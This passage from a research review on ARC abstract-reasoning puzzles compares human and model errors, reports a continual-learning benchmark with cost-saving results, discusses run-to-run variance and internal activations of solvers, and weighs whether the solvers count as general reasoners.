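The human figures in the last two columns cover more tasks than the models' figures, so small differences between people and models mean little. Better models simplify less, and more of their remaining errors come from applying a sensible rule to the wrong feature. Their wrong rules also fit the demonstrations better. For GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, 20% of the error programs fitted some of the demonstrations and 3% fitted all of them, compared with 40% and 7% for Qwen3.5-27B. Wrong rules may therefore become harder to catch as models improve.

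LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors. Given one of each from the same task, the classifiers picked out the human error 65% to 69% of the time. When the machine errors came from the two most accurate model settings, the classifiers did little better than guessing. But people and models tended to fail on different tasks, and the models' patterns of failure were closer to one another than to people's. Extra arithmetic appeared in 10% to 16% of machine errors and about 5% of human ones, which fits Beger and colleagues' observation that models tend to treat colour codes as numbers.

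The method makes human and machine errors look more alike than they are. It starts with the correct program and allows only a few changes, so it can't reproduce an answer based on a completely different idea. Several programs can also explain the same wrong grid, and none of them is a record of how the person or model reached it. The study still weakens the simple claim that people find the intended rule while machines take shortcuts.

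### Keeping what a solver has learned

Contest solvers gain nothing by storing a puzzle, because each one appears only once. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures what happens when puzzles recur and a solver is allowed to store anything.

Their main test uses 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1, each of which appears eight times with a new input. Between bursts of practice, a rule disappears for about 30 puzzles on average. The solver begins with only an input and a label for the task. Each demonstration it requests costs one point, as does each wrong answer, and failing the puzzle costs 16. Afterwards, the researchers stop all learning and test the solver on new examples of the 25 rules and on 100 tasks it has never seen. They compare its costs with those of the same solver when its memory is wiped before every puzzle:

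share saved = (cost without memory − cost with memory) / cost without memory

If a solver spends eight points per puzzle without memory and six with it, for example, it has saved 25%. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model:

| What the solver keeps | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Every demonstration it has paid for | 37% | −1% |
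| A program for each task, checked on the demonstrations | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

The notes did not help, even though the instructions said that tasks would return. A larger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, saved 25% on familiar rules with its own notes, but saved more by simply storing the demonstrations. The notes did poorly partly because the software showed the model only six stored entries, chosen before the next task was known, so in one run the model saw the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a task returned.

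Stored programs worked well when a rule reappeared but made no measurable difference on new rules. A program for one puzzle seldom solves another, though the puzzles share operations that a solver could have learned to reuse. Only training the model's weights helped with new rules. The trained model solved about 50 of the 100 new tasks, compared with 18 for the untrained model using the same software and 31 for the untrained model in a simpler setup. Learning to use the software therefore explains only part of the improvement.

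The trained model learned partly by imitating GLM-5.3 Flash, which also had expert instructions that the smaller model never saw. Early attempts to train it without a teacher failed. Lenton and colleagues also note that they mostly tested small models on the easiest version of ARC. Their results show that practice on a few puzzles can improve a model's performance on others, but not that a contest solver could achieve this by itself.

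### What code and weights reveal

The Foundation had to infer Gemini 3's exposure to ARC from a few words in its reasoning. For NVARC, anyone can look up which puzzle collections the team used and rerun the solver with parts changed or removed.

Such experiments need repeating, because Nguyen and Trinh found from 27 runs that the standard deviation between identical runs of NVARC's solver is about two points. It would therefore take about eight runs of each version to be reasonably confident in a two-point difference. At 12 hours per run, those 16 runs would take 192 hours of computing.

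Reporting only the best run can be misleading. For the model that Nguyen and Trinh trained further on real tasks, the best of 22 runs scored 2.7 points above the average, almost as large as the gain from the further training. They also tried a quick check on four tasks before each full run, but its results were almost unrelated to the final scores.

With access to Qwen3.5-27B's weights, Mondorf and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just after it had read the third demonstration of each puzzle. In 73% of comparisons, activity in the middle layers was more alike for two puzzles that use the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for two that use different operations. Chance would be 50%. When they compared only puzzles that looked similar, the figure was still 72%.

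The pattern was even stronger in VARC's task labels, at 86%. For instance, puzzles that involve extending the edges of objects clustered together even when their rules otherwise differed. This suggests that both models learned operations that many puzzles share. But Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the models use these patterns to produce their answers. Researchers could test this by altering a model's internal activity to resemble that of another operation and checking whether the output grid changes to match.

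The code shows how a solver trains its weights and searches for an answer, but it doesn't translate the weights into rules. Recent exceptions include AlexNot, which writes readable programs, and CompressARC, from which Liao and Gu extracted a rule for only one puzzle.

A published solution can also leave out some of what its model was trained on. NVARC can publish everything it did to Qwen3-4B without knowing which ARC puzzles were in the model's original training data. Networks trained from scratch avoid this problem if their makers publish all the training puzzles.

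### Are these solvers general reasoners?

The best argument for calling the solvers general reasoners is that they solve puzzles their developers have never seen, each with its own rule. Four teams' solvers solved more than 85% of the private tasks, which they could not have done by memorising answers. Faisal, reporting the results, describes ARC as a measure of general reasoning rather than memorised knowledge. Even Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and can adapt to tasks somewhat beyond what they know.

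Case and Danger argue that symbolic reasoning alone can show non-trivial fluid intelligence. AlexNot has no neural network, so its success cannot come from puzzles in a language model's training data. A related program, AlexNot-ODE, uses the same principles to recover known differential equations from noisy measurements. That recovery is better evidence of a general method than a higher ARC score would be, although Case and Danger supplied much of AlexNot's basic knowledge themselves.

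Chollet and colleagues, the main critics of the broader claim, argue that a general reasoner should be able to handle fields its training data doesn't cover. They say ARC scores can't show whether a solver meets this standard when its training puzzles closely resemble the test. NVARC's model, for example, trained on large numbers of grid puzzles, and its vocabulary is too small for it to read an ordinary sentence. Beger and colleagues add that a correct grid doesn't show that a model reasoned with the ideas the puzzle was meant to test.

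The critics have the better case if "general" means able to learn in unfamiliar fields, because the contest tests only one kind of puzzle. But the solvers do more than match patterns. They combine familiar operations into rules that are new to them, and the better models' mistakes are often close to the right rule. Researchers could test how far this ability extends by running the 2026 winners, unchanged, on Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles with ten test inputs each, then on puzzles built from operations absent from the winners' training data.
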